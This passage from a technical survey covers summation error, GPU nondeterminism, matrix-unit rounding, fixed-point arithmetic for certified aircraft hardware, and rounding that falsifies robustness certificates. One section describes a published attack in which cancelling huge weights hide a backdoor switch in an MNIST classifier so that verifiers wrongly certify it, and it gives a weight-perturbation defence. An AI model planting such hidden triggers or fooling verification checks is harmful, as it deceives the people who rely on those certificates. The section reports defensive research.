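|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | n − 1 | γ_(n−1) · S | 0.0037 |
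| Pairwise | n − 1 | about log₂ n · u · S | 0.000014 |
| Kahan | 4(n − 1) | about 3u · S | 0.0000036 |
| Neumaier | 4(n − 1) and n − 1 comparisons, or 7(n − 1) with TwoSum | u · (size of the result) + γ_(n−1)² · S | 0.0000019 |
| Ogita–Rump–Oishi dot product | 25n − 7, or 10n − 7 with fused multiply-add | u · (size of the result) + γ_n² · S | 0.0000019 |

A plain dot product takes 2n − 1 operations, so the extra accuracy costs five to twelve times the arithmetic.

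Neural-network inference seems to need less accuracy than compensated or exact summation provides. Geyer and colleagues measured the fewest significand bits at which ResNet-18 chose the same top class as its float32 version on every test image. Naive summation needed 13 bits, while pairwise, Kahan–Neumaier and exact summation all needed 11. Pairwise summation therefore gave the full benefit without extra arithmetic. The Ogita–Rump–Oishi dot product saved no bits on either ResNet-18 or an MNIST network.

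These algorithms also work only if software doesn't rearrange their arithmetic. A compiler allowed to treat addition as associative will simplify (t − s) − y to zero, which turns Kahan summation back into naive summation without warning. The algorithms also don't guarantee repeatability. Neumaier's method returns 0 for the float32 numbers 2^50, 2^25, 1, −2^50, −2^25 in that order, because the 1 is rounded away when it is added to the error total. In the order 2^50, −2^50, 2^25, −2^25, 1, the method returns 1.

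### Exact accumulators

Ulrich Kulisch's accumulator adds products without rounding the intermediate sums. It is a fixed-point register wide enough to hold any product of two numbers in the format exactly. The hardware multiplies two significands as integers, shifts the product to the position its exponent requires, and adds it to the register. It rounds only once, after the last term, so the result is correctly rounded. The result is also repeatable, because integer addition gives the same total in any order.

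The width of an exact accumulator depends on the range of the format. The smallest positive float16 number is 2^-24, so nonzero products can be as small as 2^-48 in magnitude. The largest stay below 2^32, so covering the full range takes 80 bits. The same calculation gives 554 bits for float32 and 4,196 for float64. Summing 3,072 products takes 13 more bits, one for the sign and 12 for carries.

The standard for posits, an alternative to IEEE 754 numbers, includes such a register, called the "quire". It is 16 times as wide as the number format, so 32-bit posits have a 512-bit quire, which has room for more than a billion terms.

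An exact accumulator reduces the factor γ_(n+1) in the previous section's layer recursion to u, provided the bias is also added in the register. For a float32 layer with 3,072 inputs, this makes the factor about 3,000 times smaller. It does not change how much later layers amplify existing errors. Exact accumulation is also practical in hardware, though it uses a lot of logic on the programmable chip that Geyer and colleagues studied. The software models in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) include a correctly rounded Kulisch-style accumulator for CDNA 1, a generation of AMD's data-centre GPUs.

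### One answer for every order, at lower cost

James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen found a way to make sums independent of order without a register for the whole range. Their method divides the number range into fixed bins, whose boundaries do not depend on the data, and works as follows:

1. Cut each number at the bin boundaries into slices.
2. Add up the slices in each bin separately. Every bin has spare bits, so these additions are exact, and a bin that is nearly full passes a carry upwards.
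3. Keep only a few bins, starting from the one that the largest term reaches, and drop everything below.
4. Combine the bin totals in a fixed order.

A decimal example with two bins, one for whole numbers and one for hundredths, shows the effect. The number 47.38 splits into 47 and 0.38, 0.6172 into 0 and 0.61, and −46.99 into −46 and −0.99. The bins add up to 1 and 0, so the result is 1.00 whatever order the numbers are added in. The exact sum is 1.0072. The missing 0.0072 was too small for the hundredths bin, but a third bin would have kept it.

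The largest term is the same in every summation order, so the method always drops the same digits. Each term loses at most one unit of the lowest bin. In the method's float64 library, which keeps three 40-bit bins by default, that is around 2^-80 of the largest term. Cutting off a slice and adding it takes about three operations, so three bins take roughly nine operations per term. This is much less computation than emulating a 4,196-bit register in software, but for a neural network it would still be several times as much as the plain sum.

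### Why GPU outputs change with the load

Deep-learning software mostly aims for a weaker guarantee, that ordinary rounded additions happen in a fixed order. The main obstacle is that batch size can change the order, an effect Thinking Machines found. Zhao, Yang and colleagues explain this in *CoRun* (2026) with the example of adding a row of four numbers. If the batch contains only this row, the GPU splits it between two of its processors to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each processor gets whole rows and adds each one from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

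The batch can also affect the result through the choice of kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several such choices in programs that serve language models. The number of tokens (word fragments) in the batch can determine how a kernel divides its matrices, and the number of bytes to exchange can determine how several GPUs add their partial results. Reading the source code does not reveal which choices change the output. Two settings of one attention kernel produced different values for 31 of 32 outputs, while 18 settings of another kernel produced output identical in every bit.

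Thinking Machines addressed this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which use the same summation order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted them. In 50 trials on prompts with shared beginnings, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

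A single summation order cannot be the fastest for every batch size. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 194 trillion operations per second for Thinking Machines' batch-invariant matrix multiplication and 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard library. Summation order does not account for the whole gap, because the Thinking Machines kernel also lacked optimisations for newer hardware.

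Later systems therefore keep the fast kernels and control their inputs. Most fast kernels compute every row of a batch in the same way as long as the batch shape stays the same. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch of generated tokens to a fixed size. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape. Xin and colleagues let the shape vary but fix the few values the software uses to select kernels. Gond and colleagues generate tokens the fast way, recompute them in batches of fixed shape, and discard any that differ.

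| Method | Measured by | Cost compared with standard execution |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | Thinking Machines, as cited by LMSYS | 61.5% slower |
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | LMSYS | 24% to 55% more time |
| The same mode, with 11 requests of which one needs it | Gond and colleagues | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Batch-invariant kernels, one generation step | Zhao and colleagues | 88.4 ms instead of 19.4 ms |
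| Fixed batch shape, one generation step | Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 ms instead of 19.4 ms |
| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program | Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Fixed kernel selection | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

The rows cover different models, GPUs and loads, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The most extreme ratios come from tests where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could serve them, so the queue kept growing. The low figure for fixed kernel selection requires tuning for the expected traffic. One model took 4.17 times as long on long documents with values tuned for short chats as it did with values tuned for long documents.

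All these measurements concern language models, where prompts vary in length and requests come and go at every step. An image classifier usually has inputs of one size, so fixing the batch size and the other settings that Cankaya identified should add little overhead.

### How matrix units round

An error analysis requires both a fixed order of additions and a description of how each addition rounds. IEEE 754 does not describe the rounding on tensor cores, NVIDIA's matrix units. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that NVIDIA's documentation leaves both accumulation order and rounding unspecified. Researchers have had to work out this behavior from tests.

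Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, wrote software models of these units for eleven GPUs. In the usual case, with float16 inputs and a float32 result, a unit adds a group of N products to the running total in one step:

1. It multiplies the inputs exactly.
2. It shifts all the products and the running total to match the largest exponent, and cuts off every bit beyond a fixed number F of fractional bits.
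3. It adds the shifted numbers as integers.
4. It cuts the total to float32 length, without rounding to nearest.

*Hawkeye* (2026) reports tests that also point to truncation in the shifting step.

Cutting off bits before adding differs from the standard's rounding towards zero, which applies to the exact sum. For example, rounding 1 − 2^-30 towards zero gives the next float32 number below 1. A tensor core cuts the small term to zero and returns 1, which is larger than the exact result. Valpey and colleagues corrected earlier work on this point. They also showed that one published method for recovering float32 accuracy on tensor cores is less accurate, for some inputs, than the simpler method it was meant to improve on.

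On the V100, NVIDIA's first GPU with tensor cores, adding products of the same value can give different sums, depending on their factors. Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 and two products, each equal to 2^-23. The unit returned 2.25 + 2^-22 when 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when it was computed as 1 × 2.25. The unit does not normalise products before it shifts them, so the number of low bits it keeps depends on the factors.

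The models give an error bound for these units. In one step, every term except the largest loses less than 2^-F times the largest term, and the final truncation loses at most 2u times the total, where u is the float32 unit roundoff. Each step therefore adds an error of at most about (N · 2^-F + 2u) · S. The last column applies this bound to a dot product of 3,072 terms, assuming that the groups are added in sequence and nothing underflows or overflows.

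| GPU and input format | N | F | Error bound, as a multiple of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, float16 | 4 | 23 | 4.6 × 10^-4 |
| A100, float16 | 8 | 24 | 2.3 × 10^-4 |
| H100 and B200, float16 | 16 | 25 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| H100, 8-bit floating point | 32 | 13 | 0.38 |
| B200, 8-bit floating point | 32 | 25 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |

The standard float32 bound for this sum is 1.8 × 10^-4. On the V100 and A100, these models do not justify using that bound in a proof. On the H100 and B200 with float16 inputs, the bound happens to be large enough for a sum of this length, although it was derived from an error model for single operations that is false there.

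Suppose an H100's 8-bit unit adds one product of 1 and 31 products of 2^-14. The exact sum is about 1.0019, but by the model the unit keeps only 13 fractional bits, so it drops all 31 small products and returns 1. This error is about a thousand times what the float32 bound allows. The B200's unit would compute this sum exactly. Software can also run the same 8-bit multiplication on an H100 through an instruction that first converts the inputs to float16, so the same chip may give different results.

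AMD's matrix units changed even more between generations. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, CDNA 2 replaced the correctly rounded accumulator with pairwise addition, and for 16-bit inputs, CDNA 3 shifts the terms to a common exponent.

A certificate that relies on a model of GPU arithmetic is only as reliable as the model. Khattak and Mikaitis compared their models with real GPUs on up to ten million random inputs per test, but just 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers have about 10^77 possible combinations. A user later found a mismatch for extremely small products, and Khattak and Mikaitis then discovered a rule they had missed. Existing proofs apply to the float64 matrix units of the A100, H100 and B200, because these follow IEEE 754 and carry out one fused multiply-add after another. TwoSum has to run outside the other matrix units, because its proof assumes that each addition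 rounds to nearest.

### Repeatable and wrong

Xin and colleagues gave a language model with 30 billion parameters 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With SGLang's standard settings, the final answers to 33 problems changed with the load. In the deterministic mode, the responses were identical at all three loads, so the model got 93.6% of the problems right and the same 84 or so wrong each time. With the standard settings, it scored between 93.7% and 94.0%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

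The repeatability also holds only within a single configuration. Even on the same hardware, Xin and colleagues' system could produce different text when they tuned it for a different load, because the new settings split some sums differently.

Repeatability can hide a fragile classification. If the margin at some image is smaller than the rounding error, a repeatable device returns the same class on every run, but a software update may change it. A few runs on a device whose rounding varies might have exposed the problem.

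## Fixed-point arithmetic for certified aircraft hardware

Fixed-point sums come out the same on every run because integer additions make no rounding error, whereas floating-point sums need special algorithms or restricted GPU kernels to do so. This matters particularly to aircraft manufacturers because they train networks on clusters of GPUs but run them on a much smaller onboard device with tight limits on power and memory, and an authority has to accept that this device computes what the engineers tested.

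### What aviation authorities require

As Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, developers of conventional avionics software must trace each behaviour to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. They also examine invalid inputs, failed equipment and other abnormal conditions. A trained network does not fit this scheme, because a training algorithm sets its weights and no engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, describes this as a gap in the current approach.

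The arithmetic that runs the network can still meet the old standard, since an engineer can specify every multiplication, shift and rounding in advance and test the circuit against the specification. Geyer and colleagues at Airbus say that certified inference hardware needs predictable execution time and mathematical robustness. They think the main obstacle to robustness is that floating-point results depend on the order of operations. They prefer to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the designer configures. Its timing is predictable, and the manufacturer can show a certification authority the whole design.

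Conventional development follows a V shape. Engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up, testing the result against each level of requirements. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean proposed a W, which is two Vs in a row. In the first V, engineers prepare data, train a model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model for the onboard device and verify it again there. A 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean has a chapter on this conversion, including whether the converted model keeps the original's properties. Changing from float32 to fixed point is one such conversion.

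The standard is not finished. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European half of the committee, lists ED-324 (the same document as SAE's ARP6983) as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents due in mid-2027. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was still aiming for June 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment. It will also exclude levels A and B, the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

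EASA's own rules are also in draft (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a new issue of its guidance paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

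In its conference paper, EASA asks for evidence that includes verification, robustness testing and configuration control, but does not mention number formats or rounding. A manufacturer has no final AI-specific rule to follow, so it has to agree with the authority on how much evidence about rounding is enough.

### How fixed-point hardware multiplies and rounds

A fixed-point word consists of a sign bit, some integer bits and f fractional bits. With 10 integer bits and f = 13, the word has 24 bits. It covers −1,024 to just under 1,024 in steps of 2^-13, or about 0.00012.

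Multiplication requires a shift and a rounding. With f = 4, the integers are in units of 1/16, so 21 represents 1.3125 and 9 represents 0.5625. Their product, 189, is in units of 1/256 and represents about 0.738. To return to units of 1/16, the hardware divides by 16 by shifting the bits four places to the right. The exact quotient is 11.8125, but a plain shift drops the last four bits and leaves 11, or 0.6875. Adding 8 (half of 16) before the shift gives 197, which shifts to 12, or 0.75, the nearest available value. This extra addition halves the largest possible error, from 2^-f to 2^-(f+1).

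To predict the hardware's output bit for bit, a software model must round negative numbers the same way the hardware does. In two's complement, the usual way to store signed integers, a plain shift rounds down and turns −189 into −12, while rounding towards zero would give −11. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) point out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that Vivado, a common design tool for FPGAs, truncates by default.

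### When the order of an integer sum matters

Integer addition is associative, so any order gives the same total if the accumulator can hold every partial sum. Otherwise, the effect of order depends on how the hardware handles overflow. Suppose an 8-bit accumulator, which holds values from −128 to 127, adds 100, 100 and −100. If it wraps on overflow, every order gives 100. If it saturates, adding the numbers in the order listed gives 27, because the first sum is capped at 127, while adding −100 first or second gives 100.

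| Overflow behaviour | 100 + 100 − 100 | 100 − 100 + 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation (clamp to the nearest limit) | 127 − 100 = 27 | 100 |
| Wrap-around (drop the carry) | −56 − 100, which wraps to 100 | 100 |

With wrap-around, the sum does not depend on the order of addition, and it is correct even after an intermediate overflow, as long as the final total fits. If the final total does not fit, wrap-around can turn a large positive score into a large negative one. Designers often prefer saturation because it keeps the score near its limit, although it makes the result depend on the order of addition.

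The safe choice is an accumulator that cannot overflow. The product of two 24-bit numbers is at most 2^46 in magnitude, in units of the product's lowest bit. The sum of 512 such products is at most 2^55, so a 57-bit register always suffices. This is far fewer bits than the 554 that an exact float32 accumulator needs, because fixed-point numbers have no exponent and their bits are already aligned.

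### Rounding each product or the whole sum

A fixed-point dot product can shift and round every product before adding it, or add the full products and shift and round the total once. Geyer and colleagues call these versions naive and accurate, respectively. Each version gives the same result regardless of the order of addition, provided nothing saturates.

The worst-case errors of the naive and accurate versions differ by a factor equal to the number of products. With 13 fractional bits and rounding to nearest, one rounding is off by at most 2^-14. For 512 products, the naive version can be off by 512 · 2^-14, or 0.031, and the accurate version by 2^-14, or 0.00006. The accurate version needs an accumulator 13 bits wider because it keeps the bits that the naive version shifts away.

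If the individual errors behave randomly, most of them cancel and the naive version's typical error is only about 0.0008. A plain shift always rounds down, so its errors add up instead. It lowers each product by 2^-14 on average, so the total over 512 products is typically about 0.031 too low, which is as large as the worst-case error with rounding to nearest.

### The Airbus measurements

Geyer and colleagues studied how many bits a network needs to match its float32 predictions. They wrote their own software to run networks in any number format and tested two public pretrained models, a small MNIST network on the full test set and ResNet-18 on a subset of ImageNet. For reference, they ran each model in float32 on a CPU with Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. They then measured the share of images for which the low-precision version chose the same top class as the reference, with a target of 100%.

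Eight-bit integers, the most common low-precision format, fell far short of the target. This format stores each value as an integer times a scale factor, so it needs an extra step after training to choose the scales. The 8-bit ResNet-18 agreed with the reference on 85.80% of images and the 8-bit MNIST network on only 54.69%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so the reference may have been wrong on some of the images where the two versions disagree. They also come from one ready-made MNIST model and one conversion tool for ResNet-18. MNIST is an easy task, so its low figure may reflect a problem with that model more than a limit of 8-bit arithmetic.

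With plain fixed-point numbers, both networks reached 100%. The table gives the fewest bits needed, counting fractional bits for fixed point and significand bits for floating point. It also gives the estimated ResNet-18 throughput on an AMD VU9P, a large FPGA. This chip has general-purpose logic and a limited number of ready-made arithmetic blocks (DSPs), and the estimates cover designs with and without DSPs.

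| Arithmetic | Rounding | Bits, MNIST | Bits, ResNet-18 | Images per second without DSPs | Images per second with DSPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point, accurate | to nearest even | 11 | 13 | 434 | 1,106 |
| Fixed point, naive | to nearest even | 11 | 13 | 444 | 1,106 |
| Fixed point, accurate | towards zero | 11 | 18 | 313 | 553 |
| Fixed point, naive | towards zero | 12 | 21 | 258 | 553 |
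| Floating point, naive sum | to nearest even | 12 | 13 | 156 | 243 |
| Floating point, exact accumulator | to nearest even | 10 | 11 | 155 | 144 |
| Floating point, pairwise or Kahan–Neumaier sum | to nearest even | 10 | 11 | no estimate | no estimate |

Fixed-point arithmetic was 4.6 times as fast as naive floating-point arithmetic and 7.7 times as fast as floating point with an exact accumulator. For MNIST, the estimated throughputs were about 3.0 million, 662,000 and 397,000 images per second, respectively. Fixed point was faster because integer multipliers and adders are simpler circuits, not because its numbers were shorter. ResNet-18 needed 10 integer bits, so its fixed-point words were at least as long as typical low-precision floating-point words.

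For ResNet-18, rounding towards zero required 5 more fractional bits than rounding to nearest with accurate dot products and 8 more with naive ones, which halved the throughput. With rounding to nearest, naive and accurate dot products needed the same number of bits, even though their worst-case rounding errors differ by a factor of 512. One likely reason is that the weights also have only 13 fractional bits. Each weight can be off by 2^-14, so with inputs of size 1, the errors of 512 weights can add up to 0.031, which equals the worst-case rounding error of the naive dot product. Accurate dot products don't reduce the error from the weights.

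The DSP blocks come in fixed sizes, so speed falls in steps as fractional bits are added. A fixed-point unit needs the same number of blocks for anything from 9 to 17 fractional bits. On this chip, a designer could use 17 bits where tests show that 13 are needed. According to the estimates, this would not reduce speed, and it would make every rounding error 16 times smaller.

The throughput figures are upper limits. Geyer and colleagues built and measured one multiply-accumulate unit of each type and calculated how many would fit if 70% of the general logic and all the DSPs were usable. They multiplied that number by the clock frequency and divided by the number of operations per image. A complete accelerator would be slower because it also has to move weights and intermediate results through memory and keep thousands of units busy. The ratios between formats are probably more reliable than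 the absolute numbers, though memory limits could shrink them as well.

The accuracy result is a measurement on test images, not a proof. MNIST has 10,000 test images. If they were a random sample of what the device will see, agreement on all of them would give 95% confidence that the device disagrees with the reference on fewer than about 0.03% of images. At a thousand images per second, that still allows a disagreement every three or four seconds. The true confidence is lower, because the researchers chose the bit width using the same images. The test also doesn't cover inputs an attacker has altered.

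### Choosing bit widths with a proof

For small networks, a program can derive the number of bits from an error limit. A simple version of the calculation shows how. Let S be the largest total of absolute weights entering any neuron, n the number of inputs, R the largest absolute value of an input, and D the error that each input may already carry. If the accumulator is exact and the layer rounds once to nearest, the error of each output is at most

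D_new = S · D + (n · (R + D) + 2) · 2^-(f+1)

The term with S is the inherited error. The term with n comes from storing the weights with f fractional bits, and the 2 accounts for the bias and the final rounding. ReLU does not increase the error.

For six layers with 45 inputs each, S = 3 and R = 10, the final error is at most about 165,000 · 2^-(f+1). To keep this below 0.01, f must be at least 23. With f = 13, the bound is about 10, as large as the values themselves. Each extra bit halves the bound and each extra layer multiplies it by S, so every layer needs another log₂ S bits, or 1.6 bits here. For 18 layers with S = 30, the total would be about 88 bits, which explains why a method of this kind can work for a small controller and fail for ResNet-18.

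Real tools give different neurons or variables different formats, because a value that hardly affects the output needs fewer bits. Finding the combination that uses the fewest bits is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for large networks. Geyer and colleagues describe a method for generating fixed-point code that Hanane Benmaghnia, Matthieu Martel and Yassamine Seladji published in 2022. The user sets the largest acceptable error. The method uses affine arithmetic to bound the absolute error of the outputs and builds on an earlier technique that treats the bit widths as integer unknowns in a linear programme. It works on small networks, but its bounds are the ones that grew too loose on ResNet-18.

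In 2023 Debasmita Lohar and colleagues presented Aster, a tool that automatically chooses number formats for neural networks and guarantees a bound on the resulting error. According to Teuber and colleagues, whose team includes Lohar, Aster's solver limits it to 32-bit numbers, and its estimates of the range of values are too loose for deeper networks. They therefore used Daisy, a general tool for numerical programs that supports words of up to 64 bits. Daisy first raises the precision of all variables together until interval or affine arithmetic proves that the error is small enough. It then tries to lower the precision of groups of variables without exceeding the error limit. This search is heuristic and may miss the most efficient solution, but the error bound is still proved.

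In *Défi Embarquabilité de l'IA*, Ben Khalifa (2026) lists synthesizing fixed-point code for neural networks as a goal, citing its lower memory and energy use.

### Controllers that stay safe despite rounding

An error bound is useful only if the system's tolerance for error is known. Teuber and colleagues determine this tolerance for networks that control a vehicle, where the aim is to avoid collisions for as long as the vehicle operates. They start with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each situation, and a proof that following the rule is always safe.

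A robot at distance p from a wall illustrates the problem of rounding error. It picks a velocity v towards the wall and keeps it for up to T seconds, so it is safe if p − T · v is at least zero. If the robot can only move forwards, its one safe velocity at the wall is exactly zero, and any upward rounding error causes a collision, however many bits the arithmetic uses. If the robot can also reverse, it can choose a velocity that remains safe after an error of up to δ.

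The full method has three steps:

1. Prove that the envelope offers, in every situation, an action that stays safe under any error of up to δ.
2. Prove that the real-arithmetic network always chooses such an action.
3. Use Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose output differs from the real-arithmetic network's by at most δ.

This separates the safety proof from the rounding analysis, so existing verifiers for real arithmetic remain useful. Verifying the fixed-point network directly is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

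Teuber and colleagues tried the method on adaptive cruise control for cars and on two networks from an airborne collision avoidance system developed under US Federal Aviation Administration supervision. The cruise-control networks have 256 ReLU neurons each, and the one that chooses a continuous acceleration has over 12,000 weights and biases. The collision-avoidance networks have six layers of 45 neurons each.

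| Network | Verification, real arithmetic | Verification with error δ | Bits if all variables use the same width | Time to generate code | Clock cycles per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 1.7 h | 655 |
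| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 1.8 h | 656 |

The first step exposed a flaw in the published envelope for continuous cruise control, which assumed that the car could always brake with exactly its maximum force. No real implementation can guarantee that. Teuber and colleagues changed the envelope and proved the new one safe for errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. For the version with three actions, they proved safety for errors of up to 0.01 in the network's scores. Such an error can change the chosen action near a decision boundary, but they proved that the change is harmless wherever it can happen.

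Giving variables different widths saved only 2% to 6% of the bits here and almost no time. The robot example benefited more. Its safety proof allowed an error of 0.25. A uniform 32-bit version had a proved error of about 0.000005 and took 68 cycles, while a version with at most 17 bits met the limit in 30 cycles.

The timing figures also suit certification, because the design tool reports an exact number of cycles. At an assumed clock of 100 MHz, 656 cycles take 6.6 microseconds. The safety guarantee covers every situation in the model for an unlimited operating time, which is much stronger than agreement on test images. However, it depends on the mathematical model of the vehicle and on the correctness of the verifier, the compiler and Daisy. Only two of the networks in the collision avoidance system have such a proof, and earlier work showed that the full set is unsafe even in real arithmetic.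 The scale is also small, since ResNet-18 has roughly a thousand times as many weights as the cruise-control network.

### Training networks to tolerate quantisation

Training can make an error bound easier to prove. In *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (AISTATS 2025), Dang, Wicker and colleagues set a maximum size for the quantisation errors in the inputs, weights and activations, and bound the largest difference between the original network and any quantised network within that limit. If a fixed-point device adds its products exactly and rounds only the total, it rounds only inputs, weights and activations. A bound of this kind then covers the device, as long as its rounding errors stay within the limit and nothing overflows.

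The exact problem is hard because each weight, with its unknown error, is multiplied by an activation that also has an unknown error. This makes the problem bilinear, meaning it is linear in either quantity only when the other is fixed. Dang and colleagues formulate it as an optimisation problem and compute provable bounds on the answer.

For training they use interval arithmetic, which is faster. If a weight lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and an activation between 1.9 and 2.1, their product lies between 0.931 and 1.071. Carrying such intervals through the whole network gives a range for each score. Training can then penalise the network when the lowest score in the correct class's range is too low, as well as when the ordinary score is.

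Dang and colleagues tested several network architectures on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report non-trivial bounds on guaranteed accuracy and a significant improvement from robust training. The images in these datasets are at most 32 by 32 pixels, whereas ResNet-18 normally receives images of 224 by 224. The guarantee that quantisation will not change an image's class applies only to a finite set of images, not to new or altered ones.

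## Robustness certificates that rounding makes false

A robustness certificate covers altered images within its radius as well as the original. But most certifiers assume real arithmetic, and since 2020 several research groups have found certificates that rounding makes false.

### Two places where rounding enters

Rounding can occur when the certifier calculates margins and radii, and when the device runs the network to classify a nearby input.

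Rounding in the certifier's own computation can make a certificate false. Suppose a classifier with a single input x computes the score 1 − 3x and chooses class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. At x = 0, every input closer than 1/3 stays in class A. A certifier that computes this radius in float32 gets about 0.33333334, which is slightly too large. An input equal to that float32 value is within the claimed radius but belongs to class B.

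An exact certifier avoids this error but can still be wrong about how the network behaves on the device. Suppose a network adds 2^24 to its input x in one layer and subtracts it in the next, so that its score in real arithmetic is x. At x = 2, an exact certifier correctly finds that every input within 1.5 has a positive score. But on a float32 device, the input 1 gets a score of 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and the device outputs class B. More precision in the certifier would not help because, as Szász and colleagues stress, the result of verifying a network in full precision is guaranteed to hold for the deployed network only if that network also runs in full precision.

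### A solver that loses a small number

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited errors in the computation of MIPVerify, which translates a network and a robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a solver. MIPVerify is complete in theory, but its solvers work in floating point and add numbers in an order that users can't control.

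The researchers built a small network in which two huge terms cancel and leave 1. The deployed network adds the small term last and gets the right answer. A solver that adds in a different order can lose the 1 and wrongly treat part of the network as always switched off. The researchers tried 500 versions of the network with 17 sizes of the large weight, from 2^54 to 2^70. Each version assigned some of the allowed inputs to one class and some to the other, yet all three solvers reported every time that no counterexample existed. The attack still worked almost every time when the large weights were spread over 20 or 50 layers to make them less conspicuous.

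They then used the same construction as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. A small change to one corner pixel turns the switch on and shifts the predicted digit by one. Every test image therefore has a misclassified neighbour within the permitted distance. MIPVerify reported such neighbours for only 4.38% of the images, the same figure as for the original network.

A verifier with exact arithmetic would have found this backdoor, because it is also present in the real-arithmetic network. Zombori and colleagues proposed a defence that requires less computation: changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. The huge terms then no longer cancel, which permanently disables the switch about half the time. In a network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The change did not affect the original classifier's accuracy, but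 Zombori and colleagues propose it only against this particular attack.

They also briefly tried other verifiers. RefinePoly, which combines a solver with bounds designed to account for floating-point error, wrongly certified 33 of 980 images on the backdoored network. Nnenum wrongly certified 180 of 980, and Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 it was given, possibly because of a software bug. ReluVal gave the right answer on the small network, the only one it could process.

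### False radii by type of classifier

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for false certificates around unaltered inputs, mostly test images. For a linear classifier with score w · x + b, the certified radius is

R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

In real arithmetic, the radius equals the distance to the decision boundary, so any overestimate makes the certificate false. The researchers searched toward the boundary for misclassified inputs just inside the computed radius. For most of the neural networks, they instead found a misclassified input first and then tested whether a verifier would certify the distance to it.

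Jin and colleagues used two tests because measuring that distance also involves rounding. The lenient test accepts the distance as ordinary software computes it, so some of the "violations" may lie just outside the radius. The strict test uses a guaranteed upper limit on the distance. A correct certificate would give a success rate of zero in either test.

| Classifier | Certificate | Success, lenient test | Success, strict test |
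|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights, up to 100 inputs | exact radius | levels off at about 50% | levels off at about 5% |
| Linear support vector machines, one for each of 45 pairs of MNIST digits | exact radius | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network for two digits, one hidden neuron, positive hidden weights | β-CROWN, a bound-based verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network for ten digits, 100 hidden neurons, positive hidden weights | optimisation solver | 60.76% | not tested |
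| The same design with unrestricted weights | optimisation solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Network for two digits with randomised smoothing | statistical radius | 0.05% to 21.11% | not tested |

Rounding makes the computed radius too large about half the time, which explains the 50% for random linear classifiers. The strict results prove that some certificates for linear classifiers are false. The evidence for neural networks is weaker because the researchers tested them only in the lenient way.

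The smoothing figures are the hardest to interpret. At the highest noise level, the success rate was 21.11% when the classifier voted over 100 noisy copies of each image, but 4.79% with 10,000 copies. Rounding alone would hardly produce such a drop, so much of the effect probably comes from chance in the vote. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the failure probability that these certificates allow. (Noise sampling has faults of its own.)

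The violations can be extremely small. For one support vector machine, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the misclassified image lay at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would fix this case, but no fixed margin is always enough. In an artificial example with huge inputs, the error in the radius reached about 1,000, though this was still tiny relative to the radius of about 3 × 10^16.

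Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the radius. With this bound, their success rate on random linear classifiers fell to zero in both tests. The bound is correct for the classifier in real arithmetic, but it does not account for rounding when the device classifies a nearby input.

### One network, five implementations

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) contradicted MIPVerify's robustness certificates without changing the networks' weights. They trained small convolutional networks to be robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran each with five convolution implementations available in PyTorch.

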